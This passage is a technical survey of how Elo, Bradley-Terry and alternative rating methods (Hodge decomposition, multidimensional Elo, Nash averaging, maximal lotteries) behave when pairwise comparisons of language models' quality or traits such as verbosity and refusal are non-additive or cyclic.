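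Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, give an example with five strongly ordered players. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60 percent of their games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. The schedule is a chain in which 1 plays 2, 2 plays 4, 4 plays 5, and 5 plays 3. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99 percent of their games. Player 2 would do just as well against player 5, but the two are linked only through player 4, who loses to player 2 in 70 percent of their games and beats player 5 in just 51 percent.

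The final ratings put player 3 about 640 Elo points above player 2, which implies that player 3 would win 98 percent of their games. The true figure is 40 percent. Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games and estimated margins of error by resampling them. On a scale where player 5 scores 0, the intervals were 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3 and 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2. Because these intervals are far apart, an evaluator who relied on them would confidently rank the two players in the wrong order.

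A balanced schedule fixes this example. Tang and colleagues prove that when every pair is equally likely to play, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks players by their average win rate, which gives the right order if the results are strongly ordered. If the results are only moderately ordered, the ranking can be wrong even with a balanced schedule. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows this with three players, where the first narrowly beats the other two and the second beats the third by a wide margin.

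Answer lengths can produce the same pattern. Suppose one model writes 1,000 words 55 percent of the time and 50 words otherwise, while a second always writes 500 words and a third always writes 400. The first model's answer is longer in 55 percent of its battles against each rival. But in a balanced round robin, the 500-word model has an average win rate of 72.5 percent and a rating about 92 points higher than the first model's. As with X and Y, which of these two models counts as wordier depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

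### Choosing the scale

Some failures of additivity disappear on a different scale. Hamilton and colleagues describe three people who play rock-paper-scissors, never choose paper, and settle draws with a coin toss. If they choose rock 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time, the first beats the second in 70 percent of games, the second beats the third in 70 percent, and the first beats the third in 90 percent. Adding the log-odds of the first two results gives a prediction of only 84 percent for the third, so the results rank the players consistently but are not additive in log-odds.

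Their strengths, however, are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the first two add up to the third, as the refusal strengths did in earlier examples. If we replace "rock" with "refuse", these are three models that refuse 90, 50 and 10 percent of prompts. A Bradley-Terry fit that splits ties evenly would give them scores that depend on the schedule.

For graded traits, the bell-curve conversion can serve the same purpose. But no conversion can remove a cycle or make the five players' results fit an additive scale. Players 2 and 3 have the same win rate against player 5, so any additive scale would have to rate them equally, yet player 2 wins 60 percent of its games against player 3.

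Annotators can also make results non-additive, even when the models themselves fit on one scale. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes a model in which people notice some differences more easily than others, so a large difference that is hard to spot produces nearly even votes. In one example, A is better than B, which is better than C, but people are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to that between A and C. Most votes favour the better item in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A. Trait labels could be affected in the same way if, say, an annotator spots flattery more easily in short answers than in long ones.

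### Separating the additive and cyclic parts

Since few real results will be exactly additive, it helps to measure how far they depart from a single scale. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, do this with the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry that splits a table of pairwise results into an additive part and a cyclic part. If all n models have met one another and every pair counts equally, the calculation is simple. Each model's score is the average of its log-odds against all n models, with 0 for itself:

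$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell_{ij}$$

The additive part of each result is the difference between two scores, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

$$\ell_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big(\ell_{ij} + \ell_{jk} + \ell_{ki}\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the sum of the log-odds around a triangle of models, which Jiang and colleagues call the curl. If the results are additive, the curl is zero for every triangle. The term "cyclic part" can be misleading, because the cyclic part includes every departure from additivity, even when no models beat one another in a circle.

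The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their squares add up to the total:

$$\sum_{i<j} \ell_{ij}^2 = \sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)^2 + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}^2$$

We can therefore calculate the cyclic share of the variation by dividing the last sum by the first. In the length example, A's log-odds are +0.223 against B and -0.223 against C, so its score is 0. B and C also score 0, so the additive part is zero for every pair. The total around the triangle is 0.669, and a third of that is 0.223, which accounts for each result in full, so the cyclic share is 100 percent.

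The five players' scores are 3.68, 0.25, 0, -1.16 and -2.77, which puts them in the correct order. The cyclic share is only about 12 percent. In the rock-and-scissors game, the cyclic share is 1.3 percent when computed from log-odds and zero when computed from strengths. Jiang and colleagues list the difference between the shares of wins and losses as one of the quantities that can be split this way, so an evaluator can apply the method directly to trait strengths.

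The additive part can define a model's score independently of the schedule. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses it this way, giving every pair equal weight whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. Okahara and colleagues point out that fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results of a balanced schedule needn't recover the additive part when the data are wins and losses. A near-certain win, for example, has a much larger effect on average log-odds than on an average win rate.

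However, the evaluator needs results for every pair. Okahara and colleagues note that any estimate for two models that were never compared is an extrapolation from the rating model's assumptions. Even with every pair weighted equally, the scores still depend on which models are in the pool. In the length example, adding an exact copy of B puts A about 19 Elo points above C.

### How much cyclic variation is too much?

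Hamilton and colleagues propose a measure of intransitivity that compares the sizes of the two parts, where the size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$I = \frac{1 + \text{size of the cyclic part}}{1 + \text{size of the additive part}}$$

They call a game "effectively intransitive" when I is above 1, meaning the cyclic share is above 50 percent. I is 1.55 in the length example. It is only about 0.40 in the five-player example, well below the limit, yet under one schedule the ratings put two of those players in the wrong order by 640 points. A limit of 50 percent is therefore too high for models that meet on an uneven schedule.

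For a behavioural profile, 10 percent seems a more sensible limit. At that level, the typical cyclic departure is one third as large as the typical gap between two models' scores. If most pairs have been compared, models with very different scores should usually keep their order when the schedule changes, but models with similar scores may not. At 20 percent the typical departure is half the typical gap, and at 50 percent the two are equal. Beyond that, one score per model explains less than half of the results, and the evaluator should publish the table of pairwise results instead.

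The 10 percent limit is a matter of judgement. A higher limit could be acceptable for identifying only the most and least verbose models. Someone who wants to say which of two similar models flatters users more should use a lower limit or compare the two directly.

Any such limit should apply only after allowing for sampling noise, which looks mostly cyclic when there are many models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the results can vary in 45 independent ways. The models' scores account for only nine of these, and the cyclic part accounts for the other 36. If the ten models behaved identically and every pair had the same number of battles, noise alone would produce a cyclic share of about 80 percent. Xing found that the cyclic part of Chatbot Arena's votes was larger than noise would explain.

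The overall share can also hide a poor fit for a single pair. *The Network HHD* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of competitions, we should expect more cyclic variation when a competitor's result against one opponent is a poor guide to its result against another. Models that differ mainly in their typical answer length should therefore produce less cyclic variation than models like A, B and C, which differ in how their lengths are spread out.

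Jiang and colleagues find the affected pairs by dividing the curl of each triangle by three times the score gap between two of its members. A result above 1 or below -1 means the order of those two may be unreliable. Among six films rated by Netflix customers, only *Witness* and *October Sky* had results outside this range, and their order changed with the way the researchers measured preferences.

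## How far do real language-model comparisons depart from a single scale?

Any departure from an additive scale lets the choice of opponents affect the ratings, but a small departure may do little harm. Two studies have measured the size of the departure in comparisons of answer quality, one using AI judges and the other using human votes from Chatbot Arena.

### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

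Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. It normally ranks models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. They took the published answers of 20 models and had the judge compare every model with every other. For each pair of answers, the judge gave a probability that the first was better. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the results, counting an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

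They then took three models at a time and checked whether the three verdicts on each instruction were consistent with one another. The table shows how often they were not, for four trios and two judges. The "no ties" columns come from a second count that dropped the tie band, so even the slightest preference produced a winner.

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
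|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the violations counted in the larger figures involve ties, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, so these figures are not rates of cycles. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that such a pattern can be reasonable. Even when A, B and C lie on a single scale, a judge may miss A's small lead over B and B's small lead over C, but still notice A's larger lead over C.

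The "no ties" columns show real cycles better. The highest rate in those columns is 2.9 percent, or 23 of the 805 instructions. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

GPT-4-Turbo had the most trouble with the last trio, whose members have similar win rates on AlpacaEval. On 217 instructions, the order of the answers never changed its preference, and only one of those instructions produced a violation of any kind. The other 588 instructions produced 67 violations. So nearly all the violations came from close comparisons whose results also depended on which answer the judge read first.

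Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing made it less sensitive to order, but violations in this trio rose from 68 to 153. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity when judges reasoned first, even though their verdicts were more accurate.

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few real cycles, even though the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96 percent of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that once they had balanced the order, other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, decided the result. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is measuring the right thing.

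### Consistent averages, changing ranks

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all the instructions, contained no cycles among the 20 models. A cycle appeared when Xu and colleagues kept only one verdict per comparison, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. This cycle probably came from noise and position bias, since it was absent from the more careful averages.

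The averages still did not fit an additive scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo won 50 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. On an additive scale, GPT-4-Turbo would therefore also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. The difference is about 33 Elo points, although with only 805 instructions, sampling noise could explain part of it.

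Xu and colleagues also ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only a fifth of the models had the same rank every time, and on average, two rankings put 61 percent of the models in the same position. As defined in the previous section, the measured win rates were weakly ordered but not strongly ordered. When results are strongly ordered, the better of two models does at least as well as the other against every opponent, so every baseline gives the same ranking.

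This instability may be less serious than it appears, because two models with nearly equal win rates can swap places by chance, and each swap changes two ranks. Such swaps are more likely when the baseline is very strong or very weak, because win rates then saturate near 0% or 100%.

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is a round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit. They compared its ranking with AlpacaEval's, correcting both for the judge's preference for longer answers, and used the human votes on Chatbot Arena as the standard. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.950 to 0.964. Thirteen of the 20 models kept their rank, and these seven moved:

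| Model | Rank on AlpacaEval | Rank in the round robin | Rank on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Large-Preview | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude 2 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The round robin among 20 models reversed the order of four of the 190 pairs. All four reversals agree with Chatbot Arena, but the models in each of those pairs were within 9 Elo points of each other in the round robin, so luck may have played a part. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge and AlpacaEval's baseline, so its own move from fourth to third is hard to interpret.

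Correcting for length mattered far more than changing the opponents. The correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.814 to 0.950, whereas switching to a round robin without it raised the correlation only to 0.854. The length correction also moved Yi-34B from 7th to 14th on AlpacaEval, while the round robin moved no model more than two places.

These models and judges date from 2023 and 2024, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline also matters for more recent models, with all five judges they tried. They attribute this to saturation and assume that verdicts averaged over a whole benchmark are close enough to transitive, so their result is not further evidence of cycles.

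The effect isn't always large. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, repeated its evaluation with Claude Opus 4.1 as the baseline. The win rates shifted, but the rankings stayed largely the same.

### Votes between related models

Human votes show more clearly where a single scale fails. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They suspected that the Bradley-Terry model would do worst on closely related models, such as two versions of the same model.

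Before looking at any votes, they sorted the pairs by how closely the two models were related. They then added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k\,(r_i - r_j)$$

For unrelated models, k is 1. Each type of relation gets its own k, which the fit estimates together with the scores. A value above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the two scores imply. For example, if k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55 percent becomes 57 percent, and 70 percent becomes 76 percent.

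The table shows the results, leaving out tied votes. The last column comes from a smaller set of about 136,000 votes from 2025.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier, 2023–24 (95% interval) | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same company, different generation | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

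Votes are more decisive when the two models are more closely related. The 2025 multipliers are also above 1, but they are less certain. Together they differ clearly from a plain Bradley-Terry fit (p = 0.004), though there is too little data to estimate each one precisely.

Because the scores and multipliers come from the same fit, Bakshi and colleagues checked the result without a rating model, using an approach similar to the common-opponent method from tennis. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. If one scale fits every pair, the direct log-odds should equal the indirect ones on average, so plotting direct against indirect should give a slope of 1.

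The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from the same company. The two sets of votes don't overlap, so this is good evidence that the pattern is not a side effect of the fitting.

Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 head-to-head votes, excluding ties, but the two models' results against other models imply a win rate of only 60.3 percent. The 70B model's Elo lead is therefore about 105 points based on the direct votes and about 73 points based on the votes against other models.

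Related models also tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44 percent of battles between versions and 43 percent between sizes, compared with 35 percent between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. These figures are more relevant to trait strength, which handles ties the same way.

A likely explanation is that relatives share most of their quirks. Suppose a voter's opinion of each answer is the model's overall quality plus some random variation, and that the variation has a correlation ρ between the two models. The shared part cancels when the voter compares the answers, so the better model wins more consistently. If unrelated models have no such correlation, the multiplier is

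$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. In the 2025 data, similarity in wording predicted how decisive the votes were, and the family labels added little to the prediction. In the older data, the labels still improved it. Arena votes can't show whether this effect occurs within each voter's judgement or arises because different voters care about different features that related models share.

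Xing's limited-attention model predicts the opposite, that votes will be less decisive when a pair is hard to tell apart. The high tie rate fits this prediction, but the votes that pick a winner do not.

### Small changes to the leaderboard, larger errors for some pairs

Correcting for family relations hardly changed the leaderboard. The rank correlation between the rankings before and after the correction was 0.9999. Scores changed by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. About 89 percent of votes were between unrelated models, so the few unusual pairs had little influence on the scores.

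The family effect is also small by the measure used in the previous section. If related and unrelated pairs had equally large score gaps, the effect would account for roughly 0.3 percent of the variation in log-odds, far below the suggested limit of 10 percent.

Family relations are not the only departure from a single scale, since the variance of the results was 1.71 times what chance alone would produce. But Bakshi and colleagues found little sign of stable cycles that a richer model could learn. They tested a model designed to represent cycles, with four extra parameters for each language model. It reduced the prediction error on held-out votes by at most 0.02 percent, and it did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs that were not in the data used to fit it. Their own correction, with six extra parameters in total, reduced the error by about 0.1 percent, mostly by predicting ties better.

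For Arena votes, the additive scale approximates the overall order of models well but is less accurate for the odds between related models. On held-out votes, plain Bradley-Terry scores put those odds about 9 percent too close to even on the log-odds scale. This is a problem for developers, because the comparison they care about most is often between a new model and the one it replaces.

In simulations based on their fitted model, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a new version's win rate against the old one from its battles with unrelated models. The estimate stayed about 2.5 percentage points off no matter how many of these votes they added. About 260 votes comparing the two versions directly brought the typical error down to 3 points, and further direct votes reduced it towards zero.

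The small effect on the leaderboard also depends on Arena's mix of pairs. When votes don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, the sampling rule can affect rankings, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also notes. An evaluator who mostly compared each model with its predecessor would give the unusual pairs much more weight than Arena does.

### The missing evidence on traits

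All of this concerns votes for the better answer. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether trait labels on language-model answers fit a single scale. The ten-model study described at the start can't provide one, because it compared each model only with GPT-4o. Checking for a cycle requires at least three models that have all been compared with one another.

The closest evidence comes from Brocai and Becker, who tested six AI judges on 200 excerpts from English school texts. The judges compared how easy the texts were to understand, which is closer to a trait than overall quality is. A verdict that changed with the order of the texts counted as a tie. None of the judges produced a cycle. Depending on the judge, 4 to 27 percent of trios contained two ties and one clear difference, a pattern that can arise when small differences add up. A second test, on student essays, produced no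 cycles either.

This suggests that AI annotators can apply a narrow criterion consistently, at least to texts written by people. But the models' average results may still not fit a single scale. In the earlier example with three answer lengths per model, a perfect annotator would consistently pick the longer answer on every prompt, and a cycle would appear only after averaging over prompts. With the AI judges of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, cycles on individual instructions disappeared in the averages. An evaluator therefore has to check the averages themselves.

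Some traits should be safer than others. Refusal strengths are additive however much the refusals overlap, so two related models should fit the same scale as any other pair. For graded traits such as verbosity, I would expect something like the family effect. If two models tend to write their longer answers to the same prompts, with a correlation of ρ, the bell-curve formula for strength becomes

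$$\text{strength} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right) - 1$$

If one model's typical verbosity is 0.3 units above the other's, its strength is +0.17 with no correlation and +0.23 with a correlation of 0.47, even though neither model's typical verbosity has changed. It is an open question whether real trait labels behave this way.

A small test that finds no cycles would not show that results are transitive, because failing to detect a violation is not evidence that there are none. Toyoda (2026) explains this in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* and offers a test that starts from the assumption that results are not transitive. If three models fit a clear order, and the higher one in each pair shows more of a trait in 55 percent of battles, the test would need about 420 battles per pair to confirm the order at the usual 5 percent level. Even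 then, it would confirm only that the models can be ranked, not that their results are additive.

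## Do multidimensional and clone-proof ratings help?

When results don't fit an additive scale, an evaluator can give each model more than one number. Other rating methods deal with clones, which are copies or near-copies of a model that add opponents to the pool without adding new behaviour. Researchers designed nearly all of these methods to predict winners or find the best player, so the methods may not suit an evaluator who wants to describe behaviour.

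### Extra coordinates for cycles

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose a multidimensional version of Elo. In its simplest form, each player has an ordinary rating r and two coordinates, x and y:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j\big)$$

As before, σ turns log-odds into a probability. The two new terms change sign when the players swap places, as they should, but they aren't a difference between two scores, so the formula can reproduce a cycle. Adding more pairs of coordinates gives a closer fit.

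The three models that pick their answer lengths at random make a simple test. A writes more than B in five of nine comparisons, B more than C, and C more than A. These values fit all three results:

| Model | r | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 0 | -0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0 | -0.25 | -0.44 |

For A against B, the new terms give 0.51 × 0.44 - 0 × (-0.25) = 0.22, which corresponds to a 56 percent chance that A writes more. The same calculation gives 56 percent for B against C and for C against A.

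Balduzzi and colleagues fitted the formula to results from eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. A version of AlphaGo using its value network beat a version using its policy network in 70 percent of games. The policy version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairs. With one pair of coordinates per program, the new formula predicted the right favourite in all three, with win rates of 72, 98 and 55 percent.

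This analysis fitted known results and did not test predictions of new ones. Bakshi and colleagues found that modelling cycles hardly improved predictions of held-out Chatbot Arena votes.

The coordinates are also hard to interpret as behaviour. If we plot each player at the point (x, y), the new terms measure the area of the parallelogram that two players' points form with the origin, with a plus or minus sign for direction. Rotating the whole plot, or doubling every x and halving every y, changes the coordinates but leaves every area the same, so A's value of 0.51 does not measure an amount of any behaviour. An evaluator would have to read the answers, not the table, to find out whether A writes 200, 400 or 900 words.

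The ordinary rating r is easier to read, and most readers would look at it first, but like the earlier additive scores, it still changes when a copy of B joins the pool. The coordinates shift to compensate, so the predictions remain correct. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) also note in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that multidimensional Elo can be manipulated by adding copies.

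### Level and consistency

The disc decomposition, from Bertrand and colleagues, drops the separate rating and uses only pairs of coordinates. With one pair, u and v, the formula is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

If the results that this formula describes follow a consistent order, we can choose the coordinates so that every v is positive. Writing s for u/v then gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

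The value s is the player's level, and the player with the higher level is the favourite. (Bertrand and colleagues call it "strength", but it is unrelated to the trait score of that name.) The value v is the player's consistency. A player with a high v usually beats lower-level players and loses to higher-level ones, while a player with a low v gets results closer to even. If every v is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary Elo.

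The disc formula helps with results that are ordered but not additive. Suppose model 1 gives the longer answer in 55 percent of its battles with each of models 2 and 3, and model 2 does so in 90 percent of its battles with model 3. As in the earlier example of this kind, a Bradley-Terry fit to a balanced round robin ranks model 2 first. The disc formula fits all three results exactly and ranks model 1 first. The table shows two sets of values that give this exact fit.

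| Model | Level, first fit | Consistency, first fit | Level, second fit | Consistency, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.10 | 4.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.10 | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A natural interpretation of model 1's low consistency is that its answers vary widely in length, but an annotator who had trouble judging those answers would produce the same pattern. The order of the levels is the same in both fits, but the gaps between them differ. Model 1's lead over model 2 is slightly smaller than model 2's lead over model 3 in the first fit and almost twice as large in the second.

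When there is a cycle, no choice of coordinates makes every v positive, so the scores can no longer be read as level and consistency. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can be harder to interpret in such cases. When they fitted the formula to online chess games between strong players, keeping only pairs with more than 80 games, every player had a positive v. Results from the video game StarCraft II were less clearly ordered, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

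Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, also found that the ordered part of either method can contradict the full results even when those results follow a consistent order. In rare cases, the disc decomposition splits such results into only cyclic parts.

Their own rating preserves the order by shrinking large wins before it fits Elo scores. It starts from the same quantity as trait strength and applies

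$$\varphi(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\tanh(\beta x)$$

In the example above, the strengths are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β at 50, all three become about 0.02, and model 1 comes first because it beats both others. Vadori and Savani prove that a large enough β always gives the right order if the results have one and no pair is tied.

However, the scores no longer show how far apart the models are. Model 1's narrow lead over model 2 now counts as much as model 2's wide lead over model 3. If sampling error moved a model's win rate against another from 49 to 51 percent, that false lead would also count almost as much as a very large one, so this rating needs many battles for every close pair.

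### How copies change a score

Model A refuses 10 percent of prompts, C refuses 2 percent and D refuses 20 percent. If A is compared with C and D equally often, its strength is -0.01. If four copies of D join the pool and each opponent counts equally, the opponents' average refusal rate rises from 11 to 17 percent, and A's strength falls to -0.07. A now looks clearly more willing to help than its opponents, although neither A nor the range of behaviour in the pool has changed.

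When all models face the same pool of opponents, adding copies of an opponent changes every model's refusal score equally. It can still change how models rank on graded traits, as adding the second 500-word opponent did for X and Y.

Elo ratings have the same weakness. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90 percent of games, so all three are rated 0. Adding a second copy of C lowers A to -63 and raises B to +63. B gains because it now has two opponents it usually beats.

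Lanctot and colleagues show that the problem can occur without a cycle. In their example, A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. With one copy of each player, Elo scores imply that A beats C about 78 percent of the time. With ten copies of B, that drops to about 63 percent. Most of the games now involve B, which plays nearly evenly with both A and C, so the fitted scores for A and C are closer together.

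Near-copies are common in arenas, because developers release dated versions and several sizes of the same model and also test private variants.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues deal with copies by reweighting the opponents. They imagine a game in which two people each choose a model, or a random mixture of models, and the payoff is the log-odds that the first person's choice beats the second's. The new weights come from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither person can gain by switching alone. In this game, each person's equilibrium choice is a mixture that no model beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

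With $w_j$ for model j's weight in that mixture and $\ell_{ij}$ for the log-odds that i beats j, model i's Nash average is

$$n_i = \sum_j w_j\,\ell_{ij}$$

Nash averages are never positive, and every model with some weight scores exactly 0. In the length example, A, B and C each get a weight of one third and score 0. Adding a copy of B splits B's third between the two copies and leaves all the scores at 0. The same holds for any number of exact copies.

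The weights can also jump after a tiny change in the data. Suppose player 1 beats player 2 in 82 percent of games, player 2 beats player 3 in 82 percent, and players 1 and 3 are almost even. If player 3 has a slight edge over player 1, those two share nearly all the weight and player 2 scores 0. If player 1 has the slight edge, it beats both other players and gets all the weight, and player 2's score drops to -1.5, a fall of about 260 Elo points. A few votes in battles between players 1 and 3 can therefore change player 2's score by that much. Balduzzi and colleagues give this example and describe their method's continuity as quite weak.

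Nash averaging can also compare models with tasks instead of with one another, as a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses the tasks that are hardest for it. Lanctot and colleagues tried this on AgentBench, which tests 25 language models as agents on eight tasks. About 87 percent of the task weight fell on online shopping and the rest on household tasks, so the other six tasks had no influence. GPT-4 came first on every task except shopping, but under these weights it tied for first with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

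### Letting the equilibrium choose the prompts

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extend the idea to three players so that copied prompts don't affect the ratings either. Two players, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model, and the third chooses a prompt. The king and rebel each want their own model's answer to win, and the rebel is penalized for choosing the same model as the king. The third player earns more when the verdict is more one-sided. A model's equilibrium rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by always choosing it.

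Games with three players can have many equilibria, and the usual ways of picking one are sensitive to copies. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a measure that treats copies as a single choice when calculating how evenly a mixture spreads its weight.

They tested the ratings on 17 models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were similar, with a few models differing by one or two places. They then added repeated prompts chosen because Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on them. After 250 had been added, Gemini 1.5 Pro was well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500 had been added.

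This is good evidence that the method resists repeated prompts, but the test didn't add copies of models. The judge model also ranked first, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating method that doesn't require choosing between equilibria. The method finds a joint probability distribution over the players' choices that minimises the largest gain a player could make by switching. It records that gain as the rating of the models that reach it, then repeats the process for the rest. Several distributions may qualify, but they all give the same ratings.

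Marris and colleagues applied this to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. In their game, the payoff from choosing one model against another is the difference between their scores on the chosen task. With T(i, t) for model i's score on task t, the opponent's score cancels and the rating becomes

$$r_i = \text{average of } \big[T(i,t) - T(m,t)\big]$$

where m and t are the model and task that the equilibrium picks together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied at the top, each helped by a different task. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at generating code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. Elo and a plain average gave nearly identical ratings to each other and did not produce this tie.

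A tie is a reasonable answer for someone choosing between models with different talents. But the way prompts are chosen is a serious drawback for a behavioural profile. A player who chooses prompts and earns points only when models differ gains nothing from a prompt that every model answers. In a comparison of refusals, the weight would therefore shift to the sensitive requests that some models refuse and others answer, and the ratings would be a poor measure of how often users encounter refusals in ordinary use.

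### Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries come from 1960s voting theory. A lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing each model, and it is maximal if a model drawn from it wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. The calculation resembles Nash averaging but uses vote margins instead of log-odds. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, define the margin as wins minus losses, divided by their total, which is the same formula as kappa. For trait labels, strength would be better than kappa because it includes the battles in which the annotator picked neither answer.

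Exact copies of a model split its probability. But the lottery gives a probability of 1 to a model that beats every other one, however narrowly. In Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of Arena votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model, so the others all got a probability of 0.

Lanctot and colleagues turn lotteries into a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating the calculation. On AgentBench, GPT-4 won the first round, Claude the second and GPT-3.5-Turbo the third. Each of the first six winners beat all the remaining models. The seventh lottery gave ChatGLM a probability of 0.56 and text-bison-001 a probability of 0.43. This method ranks the models and identifies groups with no clear winner, but it doesn't measure the gaps between them.

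The results can also depend heavily on who votes. In an invented example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers' votes rank three models in a clear order, while Spanish speakers' votes form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51 percent of the votes, the lottery gives the first model all of the probability. If they cast 49 percent, the first and third models get almost half each.

To guard against this, Khalaf and colleagues propose "robust lotteries", which aim for the best possible result in the group of users where the lottery does worst. When they grouped Arena votes by language, the robust lottery included Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. A robust lottery could help a company decide which models to offer its customers, but it doesn't give each model a score.

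### What equilibrium weights do to a trait

All of these methods assume that the people choosing models want to win. That makes sense for answer quality, since a user who can pick any model has little interest in how the best one does against weak alternatives. The assumption doesn't fit behaviours such as refusing or writing long answers, because nobody is trying to win at them.

For refusal, a short derivation shows the consequences. Model i's strength against model j is $q_i - q_j$, the difference between their refusal rates. If one person chooses models with probabilities $w_i$ and the other with probabilities $w_j'$, the first person's average payoff is

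$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i\,w_j'\,(q_i - q_j) = \sum_i w_i\,q_i - \sum_j w_j'\,q_j$$

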